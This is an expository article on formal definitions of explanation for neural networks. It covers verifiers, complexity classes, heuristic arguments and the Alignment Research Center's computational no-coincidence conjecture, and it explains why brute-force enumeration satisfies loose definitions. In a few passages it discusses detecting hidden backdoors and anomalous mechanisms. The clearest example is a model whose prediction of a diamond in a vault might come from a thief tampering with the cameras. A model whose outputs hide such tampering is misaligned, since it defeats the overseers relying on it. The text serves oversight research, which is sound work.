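# Brute-force checking and formal definitions of explanation for neural networks

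## What is a formal explanation of a network's behavior?

A formal explanation of a neural network's behavior is a mathematical object, usually a string of bits, that lets an algorithm confirm or estimate some fact about the network's outputs. It must meet a definition, but nobody has to understand it. Groups that have proposed such definitions include the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, and researchers who write mathematical proofs of how well a trained network performs. They all face the problem that a program can establish the fact without explaining it, by running the network on every possible input.

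### Networks, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical operations. An optimization procedure called training sets its adjustable numbers, the weights. Since a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, we can rewrite any network as a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. The inputs we consider then form a finite set, the input space, of size $N$. For a circuit with $n$ input bits, $N = 2^n$. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs that are ten pieces long.

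A property is a yes-or-no or numerical fact about the outputs over a stated input space, such as "the circuit outputs TRUE on every input" or "the network answers 98% of these questions correctly". The Alignment Research Center is most interested in low loss, meaning a small average error on the training data. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls low loss surprising because a network with random weights has a far higher loss.

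A small circuit from the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* shows what an explanation might look like. The circuit has 8 input bits, so N is 256. Its upper and lower halves each take all eight bits as input. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs.

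The lower half is a negated copy of the upper half. Each AND gate in the upper half corresponds to an OR gate in the lower half, and vice versa. An input bit that enters one half directly enters the other through a NOT gate, and after that first layer, both halves have NOT gates in the same places. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE.

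Making this formal requires a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a network and a proposed explanation and accepts or rejects the explanation. The proposed explanation is called the advice string and is usually written π (the circle constant appears below as "the number π"). Here the advice string could list which gate in the upper half corresponds to which gate in the lower half. V would then compare 7 pairs of gates and 15 pairs of wires and check the final gate, for a total of 23 checks instead of 256 runs.

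A verifier is complete if every network that has the property has some advice string that V accepts. It is sound if no network without the property has such a string. The verifier for mirrored circuits is sound, since a circuit that passes its checks cannot output FALSE, but it is not complete. The circuit (x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x) also outputs TRUE on every input, but it has no mirrored halves for an advice string to list. A verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound, so the hard part is meeting both requirements with short advice and a fast verifier. ARC's proposal relaxes soundness, so that V may wrongly accept some circuits as long as 99% of random circuits have no accepted advice string.

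### Polynomial time, NP, coNP and #P

"Short" and "fast" are used here as in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. If the running time grows exponentially, it is multiplied by a constant factor each time the input size increases by one. For a mirrored circuit with $n$ input bits, the verifier above makes $3n - 1$ checks, while running the circuit on every input, called enumeration, takes $2^n$ runs. With 64 input bits, that is 191 checks compared with about 18 billion billion runs.

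Size here means the length of the input as written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with factoring. Dividing a number by every smaller number can take a huge number of steps even when the number is short to write, because 60 binary digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Similarly, a circuit with 60 input bits may fit on a page and still have more possible inputs than anyone could have run at one per second since the Big Bang.

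Three classes of problem recur in work on explanation.

- **NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which "yes" has a short certificate, a string that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does any input make this circuit output FALSE?" is one of them, because a single such input settles the matter. Finding that input may still take very long.
- **coNP** is the class for which "no" has a short certificate. "Does this circuit output TRUE on every input?" belongs here: one counterexample proves the answer is no, whereas a yes concerns all $2^n$ inputs at once.
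- **#P**, pronounced "sharp P", contains the corresponding counting problems, such as "on how many inputs does this circuit output FALSE?" Dividing the count by N gives a failure rate.

Many properties that matter for safety require a network to always or never do something, so checking them is a coNP question. Suppose a polynomial-time verifier for "always outputs TRUE" were complete and perfectly sound, and never needed more than polynomial-length advice. Its advice strings would be short certificates for "yes", which would put the question in NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the same question about logical formulas as coNP-complete, meaning that every other question in coNP reduces to it, so NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open problem, but most complexity theorists expect them to differ. A definition of explanation that demands a verifier meeting all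 these conditions on every circuit therefore probably cannot be satisfied.

In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the conjecture that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem, requires exponential time. Older texts often state that it does. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of TRUE and FALSE to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new algorithm decides 3-SAT and counts the solutions in time of roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is slightly less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also solves the counting version. Neither result speeds up NP problems in general, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can add many variables. The usual translation of a circuit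 adds one variable per gate, so OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than enumeration for a circuit with far more gates than input bits.

### Proofs and heuristic arguments

The most familiar advice string is a mathematical proof. A proof-checking program reads a statement and a proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so it never accepts a proof of something false. But many facts that hardly anyone doubts have no known proof.

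The digits of π are the standard example. Preuss reported for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that each digit from 0 to 9 appears about 600 million times in the first six billion decimal places. Mathematicians call a number normal if every finite sequence of digits appears as often as it would among random digits. They widely believe that π is normal, but they are a long way from proving it. Gowers (2023) points out in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that nobody can even rule out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point onward.

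We can still estimate how often 0 occurs in π by treating its digits as uniformly random, which gives one in ten. This is a heuristic argument. It assumes no structure beyond what has been pointed out, and it gives a best guess that is open to revision. Someone who had never seen a digit of π could make this argument, because it does not extrapolate from the digits computed so far.

Much of this reasoning rests on a step that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to make precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Given two quantities X and Y and no information about how they are related, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, $\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. For example, about one in $\ln x$ integers near a large number $x$ is prime, so the chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime should be about $1/(\ln x)^2$.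 The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, and taking this into account reduces the estimate to zero (apart from the pair 2 and 3). The estimate for $x$ and $x+2$ also changes, because if $x$ is odd then so is $x+2$. All known corrections of this kind together raise it by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues compare two kinds of program. A proof verifier returns "proved", "disproved" or "no verdict", and one valid proof settles the question. A heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments and always returns a number, which further arguments may raise or lower. They expect that a valid argument will sometimes make the estimate worse. They also list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, for instance that its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates for the terms. In 2022 they knew of no estimator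 with all six.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers heuristic arguments to proofs for large networks. ARC argues that a proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behavior in question. Each one adds a worst-case error term, so the guarantee gets looser as the terms add up. A heuristic argument presumes that unexamined interactions have no systematic effect until someone shows otherwise. As a result, if the network contains a backdoor that nobody has noticed, the heuristic estimate will be wrong and nothing in the argument will show the error.

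### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Looking for explanations makes sense only if they exist. On this point, ARC borrows the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

Gowers discusses the number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$, which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925… and so is less than a million-millionth away from a whole number. This would seem extremely unlikely to anyone who didn't know the reason, which comes from number theory. The expression expands into a series that begins with $640320^3$ and 744, both whole numbers, and the remaining terms are all tiny. Someone who had computed only the first twelve decimal places, all of them nines, would have wrongly concluded that the number was exactly whole. The principle implies that there is a reason for an apparent coincidence like this,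 but it doesn't identify the reason.

Gowers uses the principle to explain the belief that π is normal. If its digits were biased, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding a bias. On his account, someone who calls an unproved statement "almost certainly true" is judging which reasons are likely to exist.

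The principle is unproved. Gowers bases it on mathematical experience and restricts it to statements that are natural enough, since anyone who tries enough arbitrary formulas will eventually find a near-integer by chance. Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, is more skeptical and counts "every coincidence must have a reason" among the unproved and unprovable beliefs that most mathematicians take for granted. Extending the principle to neural networks is a further step. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that researchers it has talked to disagree about it, and has restated the principle as a precise conjecture about circuits so that it could turn out to be false.

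### Why the checker is an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations it can use for particular tasks, such as estimating how often a network fails when failures are rare. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, which they consider out of reach of plain random sampling. If the probability of failure is $10^{-9}$, a million random runs would show no failure 99.9% of the time, but a service handling a billion similar requests a day would fail about once a day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the problem for language models as estimating how likely a model is to rank one particular word piece first, given a distribution of inputs. An explanation of how the network produces its outputs might yield that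 probability without waiting for the event. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats how often a model causes a catastrophe as an estimation problem of this kind.

The other task is to notice when a network produces a usual output for an unusual reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the output. We might be able to tell them apart using an explanation of why the model ordinarily predicts the diamond, if an algorithm could test whether that explanation also covers the new case.

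Experiments so far have used statistical detectors that don't rely on any formal explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that compare a model's internal features with those seen in training. They did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Both tasks end in a number or a warning, and a program can produce either from an explanation that no person reads. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to take networks apart into pieces people can describe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) differs from most work in that field because it does not think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable to humans. But removing the human reader also removes a safeguard. A person who asked why a network behaves as it does, and received a table of its output on every input, would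 see that the table didn't answer the question. A verifier checks only the conditions in its definition, so it will accept the table unless those conditions exclude it.

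## Why does checking every input satisfy a definition of explanation?

Completeness and soundness determine which networks a verifier should accept, but not how it must decide. A verifier can therefore satisfy both by running the network on every input and ignoring the explanation. Limits on time and on the length of the advice string can exclude such a verifier, but it is easy to state limits that are too loose to exclude any verifier.

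### Enumeration as a verifier

Suppose a property has the form "the output passes a certain test on every input", and V has enough time for N forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input. V can ignore π and run the network on every input in order. It rejects if an output fails the test, and accepts if every output passes.

This verifier is complete, because a network with the property passes every test, so V accepts it with any advice string. It is also perfectly sound, because a network without the property fails on some input, and V tests every input. If the property is a number, such as an average error, V adds up the errors and divides by N. For the mirrored circuit with 8 input bits, V would make 256 runs and then accept, whether the list of matching gates it was given was correct, wrong or empty.

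Suppose instead that V can't run N forward passes within its time limit, but π may have length N. Then π can be a table of the network's output on every input. V applies the test to each entry, which may take a few operations where a forward pass takes a billion. Every network with the property has such a table, so V is complete. It is not yet sound, because somebody could submit a false table. Running the network on a random sample of inputs would expose a table with many false entries but would probably miss a single one. V would be sound if π also listed the value of every gate on every input and V checked that each value follows from the values feeding into it, but this again takes work proportional to N times the size of the circuit. An algorithm whose advice is assumed to be correct needs neither these checks nor the table, since the advice could simply state the answer.

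Long advice also gives V more time. The usual definition of polynomial time bounds an algorithm's running time by a polynomial in the length of its entire input, including the advice string π. If π has length N, a polynomial-time verifier has enough time to check every input, even if π is all zeros. The Alignment Research Center avoids this by requiring the length of π to be polynomial in the size of the circuit.

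### Why one network is not enough

Requiring V to run in polynomial time has no effect if the definition covers only one network. A polynomial bound means there are constants $c$ and $k$ such that V takes at most $c \cdot s^k$ steps on a network of size $s$. Checking every input to a network with 100 input bits takes about $10^{30}$ forward passes. This number is huge but finite, so the bound holds if $c$ is large enough.

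Fixing a number of steps in advance doesn't help either. For any single network, either a program that accepts everything or one that rejects everything gives the right verdict in one step, without examining the network. The same trick works for a thousand networks, because V could contain a list of those that have the property.

A useful definition therefore requires one verifier that works on an infinite family of growing networks, and it specifies what grows, such as the number of input bits. The Alignment Research Center gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A single circuit can only handle numbers up to a fixed length, so the conjecture becomes a statement about infinitely many circuits, one for each length. Computers have verified the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ (DeDeo, 2024, *Hard Proofs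 and Good Reasons*), which settles the circuits for even numbers of up to 61 binary digits but leaves infinitely many others open.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses a giant table to argue that growth rates matter to philosophy. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Aaronson supposes that no judge would need to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits. A table could then list every possible conversation so far, together with a given person's next reply. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes the test exists in principle. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass has to argue about resources, for example by conjecturing that every successful program needs time or memory that grows exponentially with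 the length of the conversation. Similarly, some finite check always exists for a network with a finite input space, so the claim that the network has an explanation is only informative if it limits how the computation needed for checking grows.

Aaronson draws the same distinction using known numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43112609}-1$. The phrase "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609}-1$" also specifies exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would call that number known. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of the first number, but none that is provably fast for the second. Similarly, "the worst answer this network gives to any input" describes a definite output that we may have no practical way of finding.

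This approach has a drawback, because people want to explain individual networks rather than growing families of them. Aaronson meets a similar objection, since human conversations do not get arbitrarily long. He replies that, to the extent that longer tests make sense, he is interested in how the computation required grows with their length. Growth rates can also mislead at practical sizes. Aaronson compares an exponential algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps with a polynomial one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps. The exponential algorithm is faster until $n$ reaches about 30 trillion. He defends the distinction on the grounds that polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be fast in practice and exponential ones slow. A theorem about a growing family of networks is therefore a reason to expect a feasible check for a particular network, but does not guarantee one.

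### When the network is as large as its input space

Even with a growing family, a bound that is "polynomial in the size of the network" can permit enumeration. Let $s$ be the size of the network, and suppose a forward pass takes about $s$ operations. Checking all $N$ inputs then takes about $N \cdot s$ operations. If $N$ is at most $s^k$ for some fixed $k$, this is at most $s^{k+1}$, which is polynomial in $s$.

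Some circuits are exponentially large because of what they compute. We can turn any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits into a circuit by listing every input that should give TRUE and comparing the actual input with each of them. For most functions this takes more than $2^n$ gates. The resulting circuit is a lookup table, and the number of steps needed to run it on every input is at most about the square of its size. Neural networks with exponentially wide layers raise the same problem.

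Adding gates that do nothing, which complexity theorists call padding, can also bring enumeration within the limit. For a circuit with 20 input bits and 1,000 gates, enumeration takes about a billion operations, but a limit of $s^2$ allows only a million. Adding a million idle gates raises the limit to about a trillion without changing what the circuit computes. V can then skip the idle gates and enumerate well within the limit.

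Hilton, who co-wrote the paper on rare outputs, encounters this problem with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The property to be explained is that a graph contains far more triangles than expected by chance. V receives the whole list of lines, so a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles. Hilton therefore allows V only linear time, meaning time proportional to the length of what it reads.

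| Input space | N | Cost of enumeration | Is the cost polynomial in the network's size $s$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N polynomial in the network's size | for example $s^2$ | $s^3$ | Yes |
| N exponential in the network's size | $2^n$, where $s$ is proportional to the number of input bits $n$ | $2^n \cdot s$ | No |
| A finite training set | the number of examples | $N \cdot s$, about one pass over the data | Yes, if N is at most a fixed power of $s$ |
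| All sequences of $T$ word pieces from a vocabulary of $v$ | $v^T$ | $v^T \cdot s$ | Not in general if $T$ grows; yes if $T$ is fixed and the network stores weights for each word piece, since then $s$ is at least $v$ |

Even where the last column is "yes", the enumeration may be too large for anyone to carry out. For a language model's ten-piece inputs, N is a fixed power of the vocabulary size, but it was still about $10^{47}$ in the earlier example.

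A machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second can complete a million forward passes per second through a network that needs $10^9$ operations per pass.

| Input bits | N | Time for enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^6$ | 1 second |
| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 60 | about $10^{18}$ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ years |

The last figure is about three million times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could enumerate inputs only ten bits longer in the same time.

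### Low loss on a training set

A training set is a finite input space, so V can compute a network's loss on it exactly by running the network on each example and averaging the errors. The machine above would need about 17 minutes for a billion examples. Training on the same examples takes more computation, because it runs the network on each one and also adjusts the weights, so anyone with enough computing power to train the network has enough to run the check.

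So if a definition gives V enough time for one pass over the training data, enumeration satisfies it for the property that ARC most wants to explain. The definition could avoid this by giving V much less time. It could also replace the training set with the source it came from, such as all texts of a certain length, which makes N exponential in the length of the text. But this replacement also changes the property, and V could then estimate the average loss by sampling a few texts, again without any advice.

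A table of the network's outputs on the training set would also be of little use for ARC's intended tasks. It might record thousands of cases in which the model predicted a picture of the diamond, but it wouldn't show whether the next such prediction comes about in the same way. It would probably contain none of the very rare failures.

### Do exhaustive proofs explain?

Mathematicians have long argued about proofs that work through a list of cases. The best-known is the proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a finite list of configurations and having a computer check each one. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, counts 1,834 configurations, while other accounts give 1,476. The proof assistant Coq also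 verified the proof in 2005. Cook writes that everyone accepts that the theorem is true, but that no proof has ever let a person see why. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, quotes the graph theorist Paul Seymour, who would like to know what about flat maps makes four colors enough.

Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem does much more than enumerate cases, because it uses a general argument to reduce infinitely many maps to a finite list. If mathematicians find even that proof unsatisfying, a list of a network's outputs should satisfy them less. D'Alessandro compares proofs by exhaustion to explaining why metals conduct electricity by saying "because gold does, and silver does, and copper does". A good explanation would identify what the cases have in common.

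Philosophers have tried to say what makes a proof explanatory. In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes an object from others in its family, so that varying the property often gives proofs of related theorems. D'Alessandro reports that most philosophers now consider this account unpromising.

Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, compares two proofs about numbers on a calculator keypad. Reading the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in either direction, and then back again, gives a six-digit number such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. The first proof checks each number by division. The second uses the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced, so they have the form $a$, $a+d$ and $a+2d$. The six-digit number then equals $1221(91a + 10d)$, and 1221 is $3 \times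 11 \times 37$. Lange holds that only the second proof explains the result, because it derives the shared divisibility from another property that all sixteen numbers share. A brute-force proof uses every feature of the problem and singles out none as responsible. The two ways of checking the mirrored circuit differ in the same respect. The 256 runs treat each input separately, while the correspondence between the two halves gives one reason that covers all of them.

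On Lange's account, some facts have no explanation. The decimal expansion of $e$ begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row. Lange cites Gowers, who puts the chance of such an early repetition at one in several thousand and says mathematicians see it as an amusing coincidence that needs no explanation. This is consistent with Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which covers only outrageous coincidences. A formal version of the principle therefore has to specify how unlikely a property must be before we can expect a reason for it.

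Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, calls a true general statement accidental if it has no unified proof, meaning that every proof must split into many separate cases. Baker would count Goldbach's conjecture as accidental even if a single argument covered all sufficiently large numbers, provided the remaining numbers had to be checked one at a time. For Baker, being accidental is a matter of degree, because the best proof may need more or fewer cases. Some properties of networks may be accidents of this kind. For example, a network that has memorized a phone book gives the right number for every name, but any account of why all its answers are correct may have to be nearly as long as the phone book.

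Other philosophers think that individual cases can explain a general truth. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2012) argue for this in *Explanation by induction?*, while defending some proofs by induction. They begin with finite domains, where "every input gives TRUE" holds exactly when "the first input gives TRUE, and the second input gives TRUE, and so on" holds. The parts of a true "and" statement help explain why it is true, so by analogy the instances of a general statement help explain it too. On this view, a complete table of outputs explains why a network always outputs TRUE.

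The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. A table shows that the general statement is true because it holds for each input, but it doesn't show why all the inputs agree. Baker allows both kinds of explanation, calling the table a "bottom-up" explanation of the components and a reason for the agreement a "top-down" explanation of the whole. The Alignment Research Center needs something closer to the top-down kind, because only a reason that covers many inputs at once can be much shorter than the table or apply to inputs outside it.

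Some facts may have no explanation beyond a long check. Lerma's *"Mere" correctness of a proof* quotes the mathematician Timothy Chow on the theorem that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Chow finds it hard to imagine an explanatory proof of this theorem that avoids brute-force calculation.

DeDeo accepts that an exhaustive proof can be a reason if it is short enough. For example, a teacher can explain to 83 students why their groups are unequal by trying every smaller group size and finding that none divides the class evenly. But if Goldbach's conjecture failed for some number with a thousand digits, one could prove the failure by subtracting every smaller prime from that number and showing that the result is never prime. An undergraduate could write the program, but the proof would have more than $10^{995}$ cases. DeDeo regards exponentially long proofs as bad reasons and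 proposes a weaker version of Gowers's principle, in which every apparently outrageous coincidence has a "reasonably efficient proof". He notes that this assumes a lot, because if NP and coNP differ, many true statements of propositional logic have no efficient proof, and it would be surprising if mathematicians nearly always happened to work on the ones that do.

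## Does every very unlikely circuit property have an explanation that is quick to check?

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) restated Gowers's no-coincidence principle as a precise claim about circuits. It published the claim in 2025 as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture concerns a property that random circuits almost never have. If it is true, every circuit with that property has a short advice string that lets a fast verifier tell that the circuit is special. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

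### The conjecture

The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different pairs of bits all give 0. The Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, is reversible because applying it twice restores the original bits. A circuit built from reversible gates never sends two inputs to the same output, so it computes a permutation, a rearrangement of all the bit strings of a given length.

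Let C be a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. C has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a single polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

- For every C that has P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

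The circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the $n$ final zeros of an input into ones. V can check this from the gates without advice. Other circuits may have P for reasons that are much harder to find, and the advice string is meant to supply those reasons.

To make "random" precise, ARC suggests circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. In each layer, the wires are randomly assigned to gates, three to a gate, and each gate is drawn uniformly from the $8! = 40{,}320$ reversible gates on three bits. ARC thinks the details hardly matter as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix the bits well. Some choices would make the conjecture trivial, though. For example, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output, so it never has P, and a verifier that rejects everything would meet both conditions.

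V has no time for enumeration on these circuits. They have $n^3$ gates, while $2^{2n}$ inputs end in $n$ zeros.

### How unlikely the property is

ARC estimates the probability of P by treating a random reversible circuit as a random permutation. An input that ends in $n$ zeros has $2n$ free bits, so there are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. Each one gives an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average $2^{2n} \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^n$ of them do. C has P only if none do. If the inputs behave independently, the probability of this is $(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}$, or about $e^{-2^n}$, because $1-t$ is close to $e^{-t}$ when $t$ is small.

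With $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 input bits, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. We should expect 1,024 hits. The probability of no hits is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

This heuristic argument rests on an unproved assumption about random circuits. Gowers introduced circuits of this kind in 1996 (He and O'Donnell, 2024, *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*). Gowers wanted to know whether they are pseudorandom, meaning that no polynomial-time test of their inputs and outputs can tell them from random permutations. Cryptographers conjecture that they are, because ciphers built from similar small steps seem to resist all known efficient attacks once the outputs for any four inputs look random together.

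Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, proved a weaker property called approximate $k$-wise independence, which means that the outputs for any $k$ different inputs are jointly distributed almost as they would be under a random permutation. One of their theorems covers circuits whose wires lie in a row and whose gates each act on three neighboring wires. For a fixed $k$, a number of layers proportional to the number of wires is enough for these circuits to have the property.

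The case $k = 2$ is enough to show that P is rare in these circuits. The number of hits then has a mean of about $2^n$ and a variance of at most about $2^n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity is at least a given distance from its mean is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance. Zero hits is about $2^n$ below the mean, so its probability is at most about $2^n / (2^n)^2 = 2^{-n}$. For $n = 10$, at most about one circuit in a thousand has P, a bound far larger than $10^{-445}$.

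Even the weak bound is useful, because the conjecture would make little sense if P were common. Some readers suggest that the 99% should refer only to random circuits without P. Hilton replies that the two wordings are equivalent if the share of circuits with P tends to zero. If that share did not tend to zero, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

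### Two versions that ARC abandoned

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first considered ordinary circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit, and took P to be the property of outputting 1 on every input, as the mirrored circuit described earlier does. ARC gives two reasons for dropping this version.

Random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions. Once a layer of AND and OR gates gives the same result for two inputs, all later layers also give the same result for both. More inputs merge in this way as depth increases, so most deep circuits output the same bit for every input. It is therefore unsurprising when a deep circuit always outputs 1, and there doesn't need to be a special reason for it.

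The other problem would remain even if random circuits behaved like random functions. V could run C on seven fixed inputs and accept if C outputs 1 every time. Every circuit with P passes this test. A random function passes it with probability $1/2^7$, or 0.8%, so V would reject more than 99% of random circuits. V would satisfy the conjecture without reading the advice string, and its acceptance would not explain C's outputs on the other inputs.

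ARC then tried circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and let P be the property of never outputting all zeros. A random function has this property with probability $e^{-2^n}$, the same as in the final version, but a few samples are no longer enough to tell whether it does. If $n = 10$, seven random inputs have less than a 1% chance of including one that gives all zeros, so a verifier that checked only those inputs would accept over 99% of random functions. But deep random circuits still tend to give the same output for every input, and any such circuit has P unless that output is all zeros.

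Reversible gates remove this difficulty because they never map two different inputs to the same output. ARC knows of no sampling trick that defeats the reversible version, but says it would revise the statement if someone found one.

### When we should stop expecting lucky circuits

A property that is very unlikely for any one circuit can still occur by chance if there are enough circuits. Hilton uses this to say which coincidences need a reason. For example, ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by chance, and those need no further reason. The no-coincidence principle applies only when a property is so unlikely that we should not expect any examples among all the candidates.

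ARC chose P to meet this standard, but its post does not calculate when P meets it. The calculation in the following table, which is not ARC's, multiplies $e^{-2^n}$ by the number of circuits in ARC's suggested distribution. There are $(3n)!/(6^n\, n!)$ ways to divide $3n$ wires into groups of three, and $40{,}320^n$ ways to choose the gates in a layer. The number of circuits is the product of these two numbers, raised to the power $n^2$.

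| $n$ | Inputs ending in $n$ zeros | Number of circuits | Chance that one has P | Lucky circuits expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | $10^{6{,}414}$ | $10^{-445}$ | $10^{5{,}969}$ |
| 15 | about 1 billion | $10^{22{,}809}$ | $10^{-14{,}231}$ | $10^{8{,}578}$ |
| 16 | about 4 billion | $10^{27{,}907}$ | $10^{-28{,}462}$ | $10^{-555}$ |
| 17 | about 17 billion | $10^{33{,}728}$ | $10^{-56{,}924}$ | $10^{-23{,}196}$ |
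| 20 | about 1 trillion | $10^{56{,}033}$ | $10^{-455{,}391}$ | $10^{-399{,}358}$ |

So a chance of $10^{-445}$ is not outrageous when there are $10^{6{,}414}$ circuits. We should no longer expect lucky circuits from $n = 16$ on, or from $n = 17$ on if the order in which wires enter a gate matters. Enumeration is still easy at that size. With $n = 17$, a circuit has 4,913 gates and $2^{34}$ relevant inputs, and the machine from the previous section, at $10^{15}$ operations per second, would check all the inputs in under a tenth of a second.

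The conjecture is therefore about what happens as $n$ grows. For $n$ up to 15 or 16, there should be vast numbers of circuits that have P for no reason, but V can still enumerate their inputs, because a polynomial time limit allows enumeration up to any fixed $n$. Enumeration soon becomes impossible for larger $n$, but by then there should be no circuits left that have P for no reason.

There are infinitely many circuits, but the chance of P shrinks so much faster than the number of circuits grows that the expected number satisfying P by chance, over all $n \geq 17$, is below $10^{-19{,}000}$. For deeper circuits, V must handle every size, and there are more large circuits than small ones. Even so, one is likely to satisfy P by chance only when circuits have almost $2^n$ gates. At that size, checking $2^{2n}$ inputs takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit, so V can check them all.

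The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ includes only circuits that have P by chance, so the true share of circuits with P is higher. For $n = 17$, the estimate is about $10^{-56{,}924}$. But at least one of the $10^{33{,}728}$ circuits has P because its first layer flips every bit and its later layers change nothing, so the true share is at least $10^{-33{,}728}$.

### Evidence from small circuits

ARC has tested the idea on small reversible circuits. It drew circuits at random from those with property P and found that their structure made it immediately obvious why they had P.

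A simple kind of structure may explain the experiment's result. Suppose that the other wires never influence one of the last $n$ wires, and that gates flip its bit an odd number of times. A 0 on that wire then always becomes a 1, so the circuit has P. Of the 40,320 gates, one in 35 prevents other wires from influencing a given wire. With $n = 10$ and 100 layers, about one circuit in $10^{154}$ has P for this reason, compared with one in $10^{445}$ by luck. A circuit drawn at random from those with P will almost certainly have visible structure, even though about $10^{5{,}969}$ other circuits should have P by luck.

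The experiment therefore supports the claim that circuits with P usually have a reason for it. The conjecture is stronger because it requires V to accept every circuit with P, including any rare ones that lack visible structure, which random draws would almost never turn up.

### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has P is a coNP-hard problem, meaning that every question in coNP reduces to it. To show this, the Alignment Research Center starts with an ordinary circuit B that has $n$ input bits and one output bit. It then defines a reversible circuit $C'$ on three blocks of $n$ bits, written $x$, $y$ and $z$:

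- If $B(x) = 1$, $C'$ leaves all three blocks unchanged.
- If $B(x) = 0$, $C'$ flips every bit of $z$ and leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged.

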